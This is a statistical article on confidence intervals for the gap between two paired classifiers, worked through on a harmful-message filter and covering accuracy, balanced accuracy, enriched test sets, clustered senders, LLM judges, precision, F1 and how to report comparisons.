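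When coverage must be guaranteed, as in a regulatory submission or a contract with a penalty, an exact unconditional interval is the right choice if there are few enough positives to compute it. Analysts who must report the exact McNemar test can pair it with Fay and Lumbard's interval, which matches it. The mid-p test has no good matching interval for the gap. The mid-p version of the conditional method matches it, but its mean coverage in Newcombe's calculations was only 76.4%. An analyst who prefers the mid-p test can report it with Tango's or the Bonett-Price interval, but the test and the interval will occasionally disagree.

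The platform should choose its method before looking at the results. With six wins to one, an analyst who tried several methods could find one whose interval excludes zero and another whose interval includes it.

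## What changes when the measure is accuracy instead of recall?

The platform's comparison has so far used only its 40 harmful messages. Accuracy counts all 2,000, so it also depends on how A and B handle the 1,960 harmless ones. A classifier is right about a harmless message if it lets the message pass, and its specificity is the share of harmless messages that it lets pass. Suppose the full results are:

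| Messages | Both right (a) | Only A right (b) | Only B right (c) | Neither right (d) | Total (n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 28 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| Harmless | 1,919 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 1,960 |
| All | 1,947 | 15 | 13 | 25 | 2,000 |

A's specificity is 1,928/1,960, or 98.4%, and B's is 1,931/1,960, or 98.5%. In total, A classifies 1,962 messages correctly, an accuracy of 98.1%, and B classifies 1,960 correctly, an accuracy of 98.0%.

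### Splitting the accuracy gap

Write π for the share of positives in the test set, here 0.02. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity.

A and B saw the same messages, so π is the same for both, and subtracting B's accuracy from A's gives

accuracy gap = π × recall gap + (1 − π) × specificity gap.

For the platform, the accuracy gap is 0.02 × 12.5 − 0.98 × 0.153 = 0.25 − 0.15, or 0.1 points. A correctly classifies five more harmful messages than B but three fewer harmless ones, a net lead of two in 2,000.

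When positives are rare, even a large difference in recall changes accuracy only slightly. If 2% of messages are harmful and two classifiers have equal specificity, their accuracies differ by only 2 percentage points even when one catches every harmful message and the other catches none.

### A narrow interval for a different question

With b = 15, c = 13 and n = 2,000, the Bonett-Price interval for the accuracy gap is 0.10 ± 0.54 points, or −0.4 to 0.6. The interval for the recall gap ran from −1.6 to 25.4 points, about 25 times as wide.

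The accuracy interval is narrow in percentage points because the gap is divided by the total number of messages. Counted in messages, the accuracy gap is 2 ± 10.7, while the recall gap is 5 ± 5.7. The accuracy interval is wider in messages because it includes 21 disagreements on harmless messages, which add noise to the total but don't affect recall.

The interval correctly estimates the difference in total errors between A and B on this mix of messages. Per 2,000 messages, A might make anywhere from 13 fewer errors than B to 9 more. That would be all the information needed by a platform that considers a needless flag as bad as a missed threat, but it is not evidence that A and B are equally good at finding harmful messages.

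Accuracy can't separate A from a classifier that never flags anything. That classifier's accuracy is 98.0%, exactly the same as B's. Compared with it, A gets 34 more messages right by catching harmful ones but 32 more wrong by flagging harmless ones, and the interval for A's lead runs from −0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calls accuracy inappropriate for imbalanced categories for this reason.

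If the two specificities were equal, a recall gap of 12.5 points would produce an accuracy gap of only 0.25 points. If the classifiers also kept disagreeing as often as they do now, the Wald interval for accuracy would need about 8,600 messages to exclude zero, compared with about 2,000 for the recall interval. The classifier with the higher accuracy can also be the worse one for the platform's purpose. If B alone had been right about 15 harmless messages instead of 12, B would have had the higher accuracy, even though A still caught five more threats.

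### When both models are nearly always right

With 28 discordant messages, the Wald interval for the accuracy gap is almost the same as the Bonett-Price interval. But even a large test set can have few discordant items, and accuracy intervals are then unreliable in the same way as recall intervals. One cause of few discordant items is high accuracy, since two models can't disagree on more items than the total number of errors they make.

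One current example is CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent solved all 39 tasks and several others solved 38, or 97.4%. Because the best agent had no failures, its paired table with any other agent follows from their two scores. Against an agent that solved 38, b is 1 and c is 0. The Wald interval for the gap runs from −2.4 to 7.5 points, and the Bonett-Price interval from −5.8 to 10.7.

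When two agents each solve 38 of 39 tasks, the interval for the difference in their accuracy depends on whether they failed the same task. If they did, the Wald interval has zero width and the Bonett-Price interval extends 6.8 points either side of zero. If they failed different tasks, the Bonett-Price margin is 9.6 points. The separate Wilson intervals that Nadgir and colleagues print beside each score are the same in both cases.

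The best agent's Bonett-Price interval excludes zero only against agents that failed at least five tasks (a score of 87.2% or lower). The team also found 15 errors, including wrong reference answers, in an earlier 45-task version of the benchmark. One such error could create or erase the gap between first and second place. The team suggests comparing the leading agents on cost and reliability instead.

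How many benchmarks count as nearly solved depends on the measure. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated, meaning that the gap between the first and fifth models was small relative to the estimated noise. Their noise estimate does not account for the models being tested on the same questions. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, it also replaces the number of questions with its square root, so 1,000 questions count as about 32.

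If the first and fifth models score 95% and 93% on 1,000 questions, the index would rate the benchmark as highly saturated. But if only the first model is right on 40 questions and only the fifth on 20, the Bonett-Price interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, which excludes zero. The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether two particular models differ. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the ranking changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. They also found that larger test sets saturate less, which is plausible but partly follows from the formula.

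### Rare failures in safety tests

Safety tests can have the same problem even with thousands of items when failures are rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% (± 0.15%) of harmful child-safety requests and the older Opus 5 to 100%, with no margin given. The range for Fable 5.1 extends above 100%. The missing margin for Opus 5 is also consistent with a Wald interval, whose standard error is zero at a perfect score.

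Suppose two models pass all 2,000 prompts in a test. The Bonett-Price interval for the gap between them would extend 0.14 percentage points either side of zero, so one model could still fail up to 1,400 more times than the other over a million similar requests. If one model had failed twice and the other never, the interval would run from −0.1 to 0.3 points, so the test would not show which was safer.

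### When two models nearly always agree

Discordant items can be scarce even when neither model is very accurate. Two versions of one classifier might both have an accuracy of 70% and differ on only three of 10,000 test items. The Wald interval is then unreliable despite the large test set, as Newcombe's 1998 calculations for large samples showed.

Agreement does save labeling work. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compare successive versions of a language model and skip scoring responses whose scores would cancel from the difference. For two small models, this removed 56% and 90% of the scores still needed after reusing duplicates, though their sampling method was designed to produce matching responses. The skipped responses still count toward the sample size.

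The same shortcut works for the accuracy gap between A and B, which give different labels to only 28 of the 2,000 messages. When they give a message the same label, they are both right or both wrong. Reviewers could therefore get the accuracy gap and its interval by labeling only the 28 messages where A and B differ. For the recall gap, they would also need to know how many of the other 1,972 messages are harmful.

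### An interval for balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity, so the harmful messages as a group count as much as the harmless ones. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) describes it as recall averaged over classes, and ordinary accuracy as recall averaged over items. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) notes that the two are equal when the classes are the same size. A's balanced accuracy is 91.7% and B's is 85.5%, while a classifier that never flags anything gets 50%. The gap between A and B is (12.5 − 0.153)/2, or 6.17 points.

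An interval for this gap comes from combining the separate intervals for recall and specificity:

1. The Bonett-Price interval for the recall gap, from the 40 harmful messages, is −1.6 to 25.4 points. Its limits are 14.1 points below the estimate and 12.9 above it.
2. The interval for the specificity gap, from the 1,960 harmless messages, is −0.63 to 0.33 points. Its limits are 0.48 points either side of the estimate.
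3. Halve each distance and combine the halves like the sides of a right triangle. The lower distance is √(7.06² + 0.24²) = 7.07 and the upper one is √(6.47² + 0.24²) = 6.47.
4. The interval is 6.17 − 7.07 to 6.17 + 6.47, or −0.9 to 12.6 points.

Step 3 needs no correlation term because one estimate uses only harmful messages and the other only harmless ones, so their errors are independent. Statisticians call the technique MOVER, the method of variance estimates recovery. *MOVER confidence intervals for a difference or ratio effect parameter* (Tang, 2021) applies it to clinical trials that divide their patients into groups.

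Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 40 harmful messages. The interval is half as wide as the recall interval only because the formula halves the recall gap. An analyst who treated the two balanced accuracies as independent proportions of 2,000 messages would get an interval of 4.2 to 8.1 points and wrongly conclude that A was clearly better. Balanced accuracy averages two proportions from different sets of messages, so formulas for a single proportion don't apply to it.

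Giving recall and specificity equal weight is also a judgment about costs. When 2% of messages are harmful, it treats a missed threat as 49 times as bad as a needless flag. Newcombe (2001), in *Simultaneous comparison of sensitivity and specificity of two tests*, proposed letting the weight vary with the prevalence of positives and the relative seriousness of the two errors, then plotting the gap and its interval against the weight. The combining steps above give these results for the platform:

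| Weight on recall | Cost of a missed threat, in needless flags | Weighted gap, points | 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (accuracy) | 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.17 | 10 | 2.0 | −0.4 to 4.2 |
| 0.50 (balanced accuracy) | 49 | 6.2 | −0.9 to 12.6 |
| 1 (recall alone) | No cost for needless flags | 12.5 | −1.6 to 25.4 |

The estimate favors A whenever a missed threat counts as more than 0.6 needless flags, but the interval includes zero at every weight, because a single summary measure can't make up for the small number of positives.

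### Test sets enriched with positives

The platform could collect more harmful messages without collecting more harmless ones. If it assembled 400 harmful messages, kept the same 1,960 harmless ones, and saw the same rates as before, A alone would catch 60 harmful messages and B alone 10. The interval for the recall gap would narrow, running from 8.5 to 16.4 points. The measured recall applies to the platform's real traffic if the 400 messages are representative of the harmful messages it receives.

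The accuracy gap on the new test set does not apply to real traffic, because 17% of the set is harmful instead of 2%. On the enriched set, the gap is 2.0 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.8. To get the gap for real traffic, the analyst has to use the real share of positives in the decomposition, which again gives 0.1 points. Combining the two intervals with weights of 0.02 and 0.98 gives −0.4 to 0.6 points, about the same as before enrichment. Having ten times as many harmful messages hardly narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty about accuracy comes from the harmless ones.

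The reweighted gap also depends on the real share of positives. If 5% of traffic were harmful, A's accuracy would be about 0.5 points higher than B's. At 1%, B's would be slightly higher.

Medical studies often have the same issue. In the coronary data that Roldán-Nofuentes reanalyses, 70% of the patients had the disease. Chest-pain history scored 8.6 points higher than the exercise test on recall and 0.8 points higher on specificity, so its accuracy was 6.2 points higher. If only 10% of patients had the disease, the same recall and specificity would give an accuracy gap of 1.5 points. That assumes the two rates would stay the same, but in practice recall tends to be higher and specificity lower in studies where disease is more common, partly because the patients differ.

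The comparison therefore depends on how the platform finds its extra positives. Suppose B is already in use and the harmful examples are messages that B flagged and reviewers confirmed. B's recall on them is 100% by construction. In the running example, A catches 28 of the 29 harmful messages that B flags, so this test set would put B ahead by 3.4 points. Adding more messages from the same source would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

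## When is a recall gap more than a difference of two paired proportions?

The intervals compared so far assume that the harmful messages are independent of one another, that each classifier's cut-off was fixed before anyone looked at the test data, that each classifier gives one answer per message, and that the labels are correct. Adding one to each discordant count helps when those counts are small, but it doesn't correct for a violated assumption. Precision and F1 need different formulas even when all four assumptions hold.

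### Cut-offs taken from the test data

Most classifiers give each item a score and flag the items above a cut-off. If the cut-off is fixed in advance, whether a classifier flags an item depends only on that item. Many users instead flag a fixed share of items. In virtual screening, for example, a program scores chemical compounds by how likely they are to bind to a protein, and chemists test only the top-ranked fraction. The cut-off then depends on the scores in the sample, so it changes from sample to sample.

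Suppose the platform's reviewers can read 62 messages, so each classifier sends them its 62 highest-scoring ones. As before, A alone catches six harmful messages and B alone catches one. A alone also sends eight harmless messages, and B alone sends 13. Suppose also that a fifth of the messages scoring near either cut-off are harmful.

If a new sample contained one more harmful message that A ranks highly, it would push the lowest-ranked message off A's list. The message pushed off has a one in five chance of being harmful, so A gains only 0.8 of a catch on average. If the extra message were harmless, A would lose 0.2 of a catch on average. Disagreements about harmful messages therefore matter less than they did with a fixed cut-off, and disagreements about harmless ones start to matter. For the platform, the standard error of the recall gap falls from 6.3 to 5.6 points, but it would rise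 to 6.6 points if half the messages near the cut-offs were harmful.

Ash and Hughes-Oliver derived the formula behind these figures and called the method EmProc, short for empirical process. It corrects for dependence within each algorithm, which arises because every item's score helps set the cut-off, and for dependence between the algorithms, which arises because both score the same items. The McNemar test and the Bonett-Price interval allow only for the dependence between algorithms.

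Ash and Hughes-Oliver compared the methods on simulated datasets of 150,000 compounds, of which about 300 (0.2%) were active. They drew 10,000 datasets for each setting, with the two algorithms' scores either weakly or strongly correlated, and varied the number of compounds tested from two to 15,000. EmProc detected real gaps at least as often as the other methods, and its advantage was clearest when the scores were strongly correlated.

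Adding one to each of the discordant counts, b and c, greatly improved the intervals' coverage when few compounds were tested. Two algorithms that each pick a few compounds out of 150,000 find almost no active ones, so b and c are close to zero, where the Wald interval performs worst. The adjusted intervals were conservative there and approached 95% coverage as the number of tests grew.

The same adjustment was less useful in significance tests. Under one of the two models for the scores, it noticeably reduced the power to detect a gap when chemists tested roughly 30 to 500 compounds, though it made no visible difference under the other. Ash and Hughes-Oliver therefore advise adding the counts for intervals but not for tests. An analyst who follows this advice will sometimes report a significant test beside an interval that includes zero, and should say which of the two will determine the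 conclusion.

Their real dataset had 85 active compounds among about 3,200. These are the results for two scoring programs, Surflex-dock and ICM:

| Compounds tested | Recall gap, points | Standard error, EmProc | Standard error, cut-off treated as fixed | p-value, EmProc | p-value, McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 32 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 321 | 24.7 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |

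The correction matters most in the first two rows. With 321 tests, it hardly changes the standard error, and the gap is clear with either method. The p-value of 0.03 in the middle row comes from one of nine comparisons, and adjusting for all nine raises it to 0.06, so the evidence is weaker than the unadjusted value suggests.

A third method, which combined the two programs' scores, had the same recall as Surflex-dock when only three compounds were tested. The simple standard error for that comparison was zero, but the Bonett-Price interval would extend 3.2 points on either side of zero.

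EmProc needs an estimate of how common positives are near each cut-off, and 40 harmful messages give only a rough one. The platform can avoid the problem by choosing its cut-offs on separate data. An analyst who checks the recall gap at many cut-offs and reports the largest needs an even wider interval. Ash and Hughes-Oliver provide bands for this case that cover the whole curve at once, and they recommend the added counts there too.

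### Several messages from one sender

The six harmful messages that only A caught might all be copies of one threat, in which case the platform would be counting one piece of evidence in A's favor six times.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. If each sender contributes m messages, it is about

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between senders. For a recall gap, the relevant ρ is that of the score D behind the Wald formula (1, −1 or 0 for each message). It may be smaller than the ρ for either classifier's recall, because a sender whose messages are equally hard for both classifiers adds nothing to the gap.

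Suppose the 40 messages came from eight senders, five from each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the 40 messages carry about as much information as 22 independent ones. Anglin recommends a further reduction because eight senders give a poor estimate of how much senders differ. Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with the larger value from the t distribution, here 2.36, lowers the effective number to about 15. If we scale b and c down in proportion and apply the Bonett-Price formula, the interval is −13 to 35 points, compared with −1.6 to 25.4 for independent messages.

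Anglin tested the adjustment on a single classifier's performance, so applying it to a gap between two classifiers is an extrapolation. In the simulations, the true rate was 90%, ρ was about 0.11, and 5 to 50 people contributed texts. When each person wrote about 30 texts, an interval that ignored the clustering covered the true rate only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, adjusting for the design effect alone raised coverage to 93.0%, and adding the t correction raised it to 94.7%.

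The bootstrap can also account for clusters. A cluster bootstrap resamples whole people with all their texts, and a hierarchical bootstrap then resamples the texts within each person. Anglin adds an imaginary person with one success and one failure before resampling, and with this addition the cluster version worked well in simulations with about three texts per person. For about 30 texts per person, Anglin prefers the adjusted formula, or the hierarchical version for measures that have no formula. For a recall gap, the equivalent addition would be an imaginary sender with one message that only A catches and one that only B catches, but the simulations did not cover this case.

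Adding senders reduces the margin more than adding messages from the same senders. With a ρ of 0.1 and 400 texts, Anglin found a margin of 4.3 points when each person wrote 10 of them and 9.3 points when each wrote 50. The adjustment is unnecessary, however, if the platform will apply the classifiers only to the senders it has already tested, because differences between senders are then fixed in the population and add no sampling error.

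### Several runs on one message

A language model may flag a message on one run and pass it on the next. If the platform runs each model once per message, the simple interval still covers the gap between the models' average recalls over many runs, because the variation between messages already includes the randomness of the answers.

Treating five runs of each model as results on 200 separate messages is a mistake. If every run gave the same answers, b would be 30 and c would be 5, and the Bonett-Price interval would narrow to 6.7–18.0 points, which excludes zero even though the extra runs added no information.

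The analyst should average the runs for each message and then analyze the 40 resulting differences. Averaging reduces only the noise between runs. If half of the variance in the running example came from that noise, five runs would reduce the standard error from 6.3 to 4.9 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 4.5. Reducing the remaining variance would require a larger number of harmful messages.

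The averaged differences can be fractions such as 0.4, so b and c are no longer counts. The evalstats package has a version of the Bonett-Price interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves its validation to later work. Until it is validated, it is safer to use a single run per message, chosen before looking at the results, or to treat each message as a cluster of runs.

### When the classifiers find the positives

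Labeling 2,000 messages is expensive, so the platform might ask reviewers to check only those that A or B flags. Reviewers would then find 35 of the 40 harmful messages and never see the five that both classifiers missed. A's recall would appear to be 34/35, or 97%, and B's 29/35, or 83%. The gap would appear to be 14.3 points instead of 12.5.

The discordant counts are still correct, so the McNemar test gives the same result and the classifier with the higher recall comes out ahead. Only n is wrong, but the error could be large. If both classifiers had missed 165 harmful messages instead of five, the true gap in the sample would be 2.5 points, and the reviewers' data would be the same.

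Medical researchers have this problem when a definitive diagnosis requires a biopsy, which they can't justify for people who test negative. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes how the denominator omits cancers that both tests miss and nobody diagnoses during follow-up. The ratio of the two recalls is unaffected, because their shared denominator, n, cancels. For the platform, the ratio is 34/29, so A catches 17% more harmful messages than B, however many both miss. van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, use this ratio for trials that verify disease only after a positive test.

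Using a ratio doesn't remove the problem of small counts. Van de Ven and colleagues simulated trials with 5,000 people per group, 1% of them diseased, and a standard test that detects 95% of cases. A Wald test of the ratio rejected a true null hypothesis up to 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%, while a score test stayed within 5%.

Unverified cases distort the comparison more if the analyst later evaluates a cut-off other than the one that triggered verification. Lowering the cut-offs adds messages that reviewers never checked, and the harmful ones among them count as harmless unless someone reports them. If people are more likely to report the harmful messages that one classifier catches, the ranking can reverse. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* warns that researchers can choose the wrong screening method for similar reasons. Verifying only B's flags, as in the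 previous section, can reverse the ranking even at the original cut-offs.

### When a sample finds the positives

Reviewers can estimate how many positive messages both classifiers missed by checking a random sample of those that neither flagged. In the full results for the platform, at least one classifier flags 76 of the 2,000 messages, so reviewers could label all 76 and a random tenth of the other 1,924.

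Each harmful message in the sampled tenth represents about ten. If the sample contains none, the estimated n is 35 and the gap is 14.3 points. With one, n is about 45 and the gap is 11.1 points, and with two, the gap is 9.1 points. If there were five missed messages in total, the sample would contain none of them about 59% of the time. An interval computed as if n were known leaves out this uncertainty.

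Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the problem for a single search system in legal cases, where lawyers must find the relevant documents among millions. In one of his examples, the system retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant ones among the 100,000 it doesn't retrieve, so its recall is 25%. If reviewers sample 100 documents from each group, the estimate averages 31%. It is too high on average because samples with few relevant documents from the second group raise the estimate more than samples with many lower it. A sample with none gives an estimate of 100%.

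Adding counts is not a reliable remedy here. Webber simulated a wide range of legal searches and found these average coverages for 95% intervals:

| Interval for recall | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Simple binomial, ignoring the sampling rates | 70% |
| Normal approximation | 86% |
| Normal approximation, one added to each count | 90% |
| Normal approximation, two added to each count | 83% |
| Beta-binomial | 95% |

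Adding two made coverage worse than adding none. One imaginary relevant document in a sample of 100 from 100,000 stands for about a thousand, so the adjustment makes recall look too low. The beta-binomial method, which Webber recommends, starts from a weak prior for each group and simulates how many of the unread documents are likely to be relevant. It then takes the middle 95% of the resulting recalls.

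For two classifiers, the same approach would use four groups of messages: those flagged by both, by A alone, by B alone, and by neither. The platform can label every message in the first three groups, so only the last needs simulation.

### Labels from another model

Many evaluations now use a language model to judge what is correct. Its judgments may match people's on almost all items and still distort a recall gap when positives are rare.

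Suppose a judge labels all 40 harmful messages correctly but also labels as harmful the 12 harmless messages that only A flags. It agrees with the human reviewers on 1,988 of 2,000 messages, or 99.4%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.87, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. But of the 52 messages the judge labels harmful, A alone catches 18 and B alone catches one. The recall gap becomes 32.7 points, with a Bonett-Price interval from 17 to 46, which excludes the 12.5-point gap found with human labels.

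Such an error is plausible if the judge and A share training data or come from the same developer. Arawjo simulated biased judges and found that tests meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate could have one of about 37% even when kappa was 0.81. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also treats it as invalid to use predicted labels as if they were observed. High agreement on all messages is therefore no reason to trust a judge's recall gap, because the judge's mistakes may still favor one classifier.

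Prediction-powered inference uses human labels on a random subset to correct the judge. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate of an average is

λ × (judge's average on the items without human labels) + average of (human label − λ × judge's label) on the items with them.

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased, because the second term subtracts the judge's average error. In large samples, a well-chosen λ also makes the estimate at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

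The platform could use this to estimate how many messages are harmful. Suppose people label a random 500 messages and find 10 harmful, while the judge flags 13 of the same 500. The judge flags 39 of the other 1,500, or 2.6%. With λ = 1, the corrected share is 2.6% − 3/500, or 2.0%, which is 40 messages in 2,000. People can also label the 28 messages on which A and B differ, which gives b and c exactly and leaves only n to come from the corrected estimate.

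The gain in precision depends on ρ, which now stands for the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Arawjo gives the effective number of human labels as

L / (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)),

for L human labels among N items. If ρ² is 0.4, then 200 human labels out of 2,000 are worth about 312. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile from about that level and not worth using below 0.2. Developers must also tune the judge on other data, since a judge adjusted to the labeled items would make fewer mistakes on them than elsewhere.

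Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per condition, with 15 as the minimum. That is far too few to estimate recall when positives are rare. A random sample of 30 of the platform's messages would contain no harmful ones more than half the time. Even a random sample of 100 would miss all 12 of the judge's mistakes about 54% of the time, and the correction would then assign the judge an error rate of zero. This is the zero-width problem again, and Arawjo suggests the familiar remedy of adding two imaginary items to the labeled set, one on which the judge wrongly says yes and one on which it wrongly says no.

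A better remedy is to label more of the messages that could matter, such as those flagged by the judge or either classifier, and to weight the results accordingly. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes versions for samples divided into groups this way and for clustered data. It also describes a bootstrap for small labeled sets, but resampling a labeled set that contains no judge errors can't produce any.

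### Precision and F1

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive. Classifier A flags 66 messages, of which 34 are harmful, so its precision is 51.5%. B flags 58, of which 29 are harmful, for a precision of 50%.

Both recalls have the same denominator, the 40 harmful messages, but the denominator of precision is the number of messages a classifier flags, which differs between the two classifiers and would change in a new sample. Adding one harmful message that both classifiers flag would leave the discordant counts b and c unchanged, but it would change both precisions and narrow the gap between them from 1.5 to 1.4 points. Putting b and c into the Bonett-Price formula would therefore not give a confidence interval for the precision gap.

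Martín Andrés and Femia Marzo (2024), in *Comparison of Predictive Values with Paired Samples*, give a suitable variance for the precision gap:

P(1 − P)/F + Q(1 − Q)/G − 2[(1 − P)(1 − Q)h + PQk]/(FG).

P and Q are the precisions of A and B, and F and G are the numbers of items they flag. The last term accounts for the items flagged by both, of which h are positive and k are negative. For the platform, h is 28, k is 20, and the standard error is 4.3 points.

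A small addition to the counts helps here too. Martín Andrés and Femia Marzo add half an item to each of the eight cells (the four combinations of the two classifiers' flags for positives and the same four for negatives). In simulations with 100 to 300 patients, coverage ranged from 90.0% to 94.9% without the addition and was at least 94.7% with it, often with no increase in average width. Disease prevalence in those simulations was 35% or 65%, so they provide little evidence about classifiers that flag only a handful of items. With the addition, the interval for the platform is −7.0 to 9.9 points.

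F1, which combines precision and recall, is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of flagged items and actual positives. A's F1 is 68/106, or 64.2%, and B's is 58/98, or 59.2%. The denominator includes false positives, so F1 isn't a simple proportion either.

*A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* (Hsu, Liu and Shyr, 2026) gives intervals and tests for a gap in F1, but it assumes that the two classifiers' predictions are independent even when they share a dataset. For similar classifiers, this assumption loses the precision gained from pairing. In a large-sample calculation for the platform, the standard error is 6.8 points under independence and 4.5 points with pairing, and the paired interval runs from −3.8 to 13.8 points. For paired designs, the paper refers to a large-sample test by Takahashi and colleagues.

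With few positives, a large-sample formula for F1 may be unreliable for the same reasons as the Wald interval. Anglin tested a bootstrap for a single classifier's F1 that first adds one item to each cell of the confusion matrix. With 10% positives and 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage, while the adjusted one was almost always near 95%. A paired version would keep each message's two results together and add one imaginary message to each of the eight cells. Four of the added messages would be harmful, a noticeable addition to the platform's 40, so this version would need its own simulations before anyone relied on it.

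## How should a gap between two models be reported, and how many positives does it take?

Many published comparisons give only a score for each model, sometimes with an error bar. For the platform, that would be "A 85.0%, B 72.5%". Those two numbers aren't enough to calculate an interval for the gap, because the interval's width depends on how often the classifiers disagreed.

### What two scores leave open

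A reader who also knows that there were 40 harmful messages still can't tell exactly how many the classifiers disagreed on. A missed six, so B alone caught at most six, and the number of disagreements is between five and 17. If b is 5 and c is 0, the Bonett-Price interval runs from 0.1 to 23.7 points. If b is 11 and c is 6, it runs from −8.1 to 31.9 points.

If the better model gets x of n items right and the other gets y, c can be anything from 0 to the smaller of y and n − x, and b is c + x − y. The possible Bonett-Price intervals all have the same center and get wider as c increases, so the interval for the largest possible c contains all the others. A reader without the paired counts can use it as a cautious answer. It is close to the interval the paired counts would give if the better model made few mistakes, since c can't exceed the number of those mistakes.

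The number of positives matters just as much, because 85.0% and 72.5% could have come from 40 positives or 400. With 400, even the widest possible interval would run from 6.2 to 18.7 points, so A's lead would be clear.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent the same 1,000 English requests to classifiers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Each classifier had to choose the user's intent from 59 options, and a request counted as handled automatically if the classifier was at least 90% confident. Taking the rounded percentages at face value, these are the Bonett-Price intervals, in points, for the smallest and largest possible number of disagreements:

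| Comparison | Scores | Fewest disagreements | Most disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Microsoft and OpenAI | 88% and 78% | 8.1 to 11.9 | 6.4 to 13.5 |
| Accuracy, Microsoft and Perplexity | 88% and 88% | −0.3 to 0.3 | −3.0 to 3.0 |
| Handled automatically, Perplexity and Microsoft | 78% and 75% | 1.9 to 4.1 | −1.3 to 7.2 |

Microsoft's model was more accurate than OpenAI's on these requests, no matter how their errors overlapped. Only the item-level results could show whether the 3-point gap in the last row is distinguishable from zero. The Wald intervals are within about 0.1 points of those in the table, except when the Microsoft and Perplexity models never disagree, in which case the Wald interval has zero width.

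### Why overlapping error bars don't settle it

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on 100 questions. Their separate 95% intervals overlap, so according to the paper there may be no statistical reason to believe either is better.

The conclusion is reasonable for that example. Even if the second model was right in all four disagreements, the Bonett-Price interval would run from −0.7 to 8.6 points. But overlap is a poor test in general. With the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the separate Wilson intervals would still overlap slightly (80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%). Yet the interval for the gap would exclude zero for every possible b and c, and the widest would run from 0.6 to 7.4 points.

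Checking whether two models' error bars overlap is too strict a test of the gap between them. Suppose each score has a standard error of s. The 95% error bars stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.92s, because each extends 1.96s from its score. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 1.41s, so a gap of 2.77s would be significant at the 5% level. If the two models' results on the same items have a correlation of 0.75, a gap of 1.39s is enough.

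If two Wald error bars don't overlap, the Wald interval for the gap must exclude zero, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors. However, the Wald interval itself can be unreliable when there are few discordant items.

### What to include

A report on the gap in recall should include:

- the number of positives, how the analyst found them, and the total number of items
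- the four counts a, b, c and d for the positives, and the same four for the negatives
- the gap and its interval, with the confidence level
- the name of the interval method
- a file with each model's result on every item.

The counts fit on one line and let a reader calculate any of the intervals or tests discussed so far. The file becomes more useful as the number of models grows. Ten models have 45 paired tables, and a reader can compute them all from one file with a row for each item and a column for each model. A reader can also add an eleventh model later or, if the file includes the sender of each message, adjust for senders who contributed several.

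Some test items can't be published because they are dangerous or because future models might train on them, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to withhold them. Evaluators can often still publish a file of item numbers and right-or-wrong results, since it usually reveals little about the items.

### When the interval includes zero

The platform's interval of −1.6 to 25.4 points is compatible with equal recall, but also with A catching 25 more of every 100 harmful messages. Reporting "no significant difference" would be misleading, because the sample is too small to rule out a very large difference.

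Sometimes the platform only needs to know that a new model isn't much worse than the current one. Medical researchers call this non-inferiority. Before the test, the analyst chooses the largest acceptable loss in recall, called the margin. The analyst then calculates the confidence interval for the new model's recall minus the current model's. The new model is non-inferior if the interval's lower limit is above the negative of the margin.

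Suppose the margin is 5 points. If A might replace B, the lower limit of −1.6 is above −5, so the data support the claim that A is no more than 5 points worse. If B is cheaper and might replace A, the interval for B minus A is −25.4 to 1.6 points, and the data don't support the same claim about B because −25.4 is below −5. To claim that the two are equivalent within 5 points, both limits would have to lie between −5 and 5.

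*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* describes the correspondence between intervals and tests, which lets a confidence interval support a non-inferiority claim. Such a claim uses only one end of the interval, so a 95% interval gives a test with an error rate of about 2.5%, provided the interval's coverage is accurate at that end.

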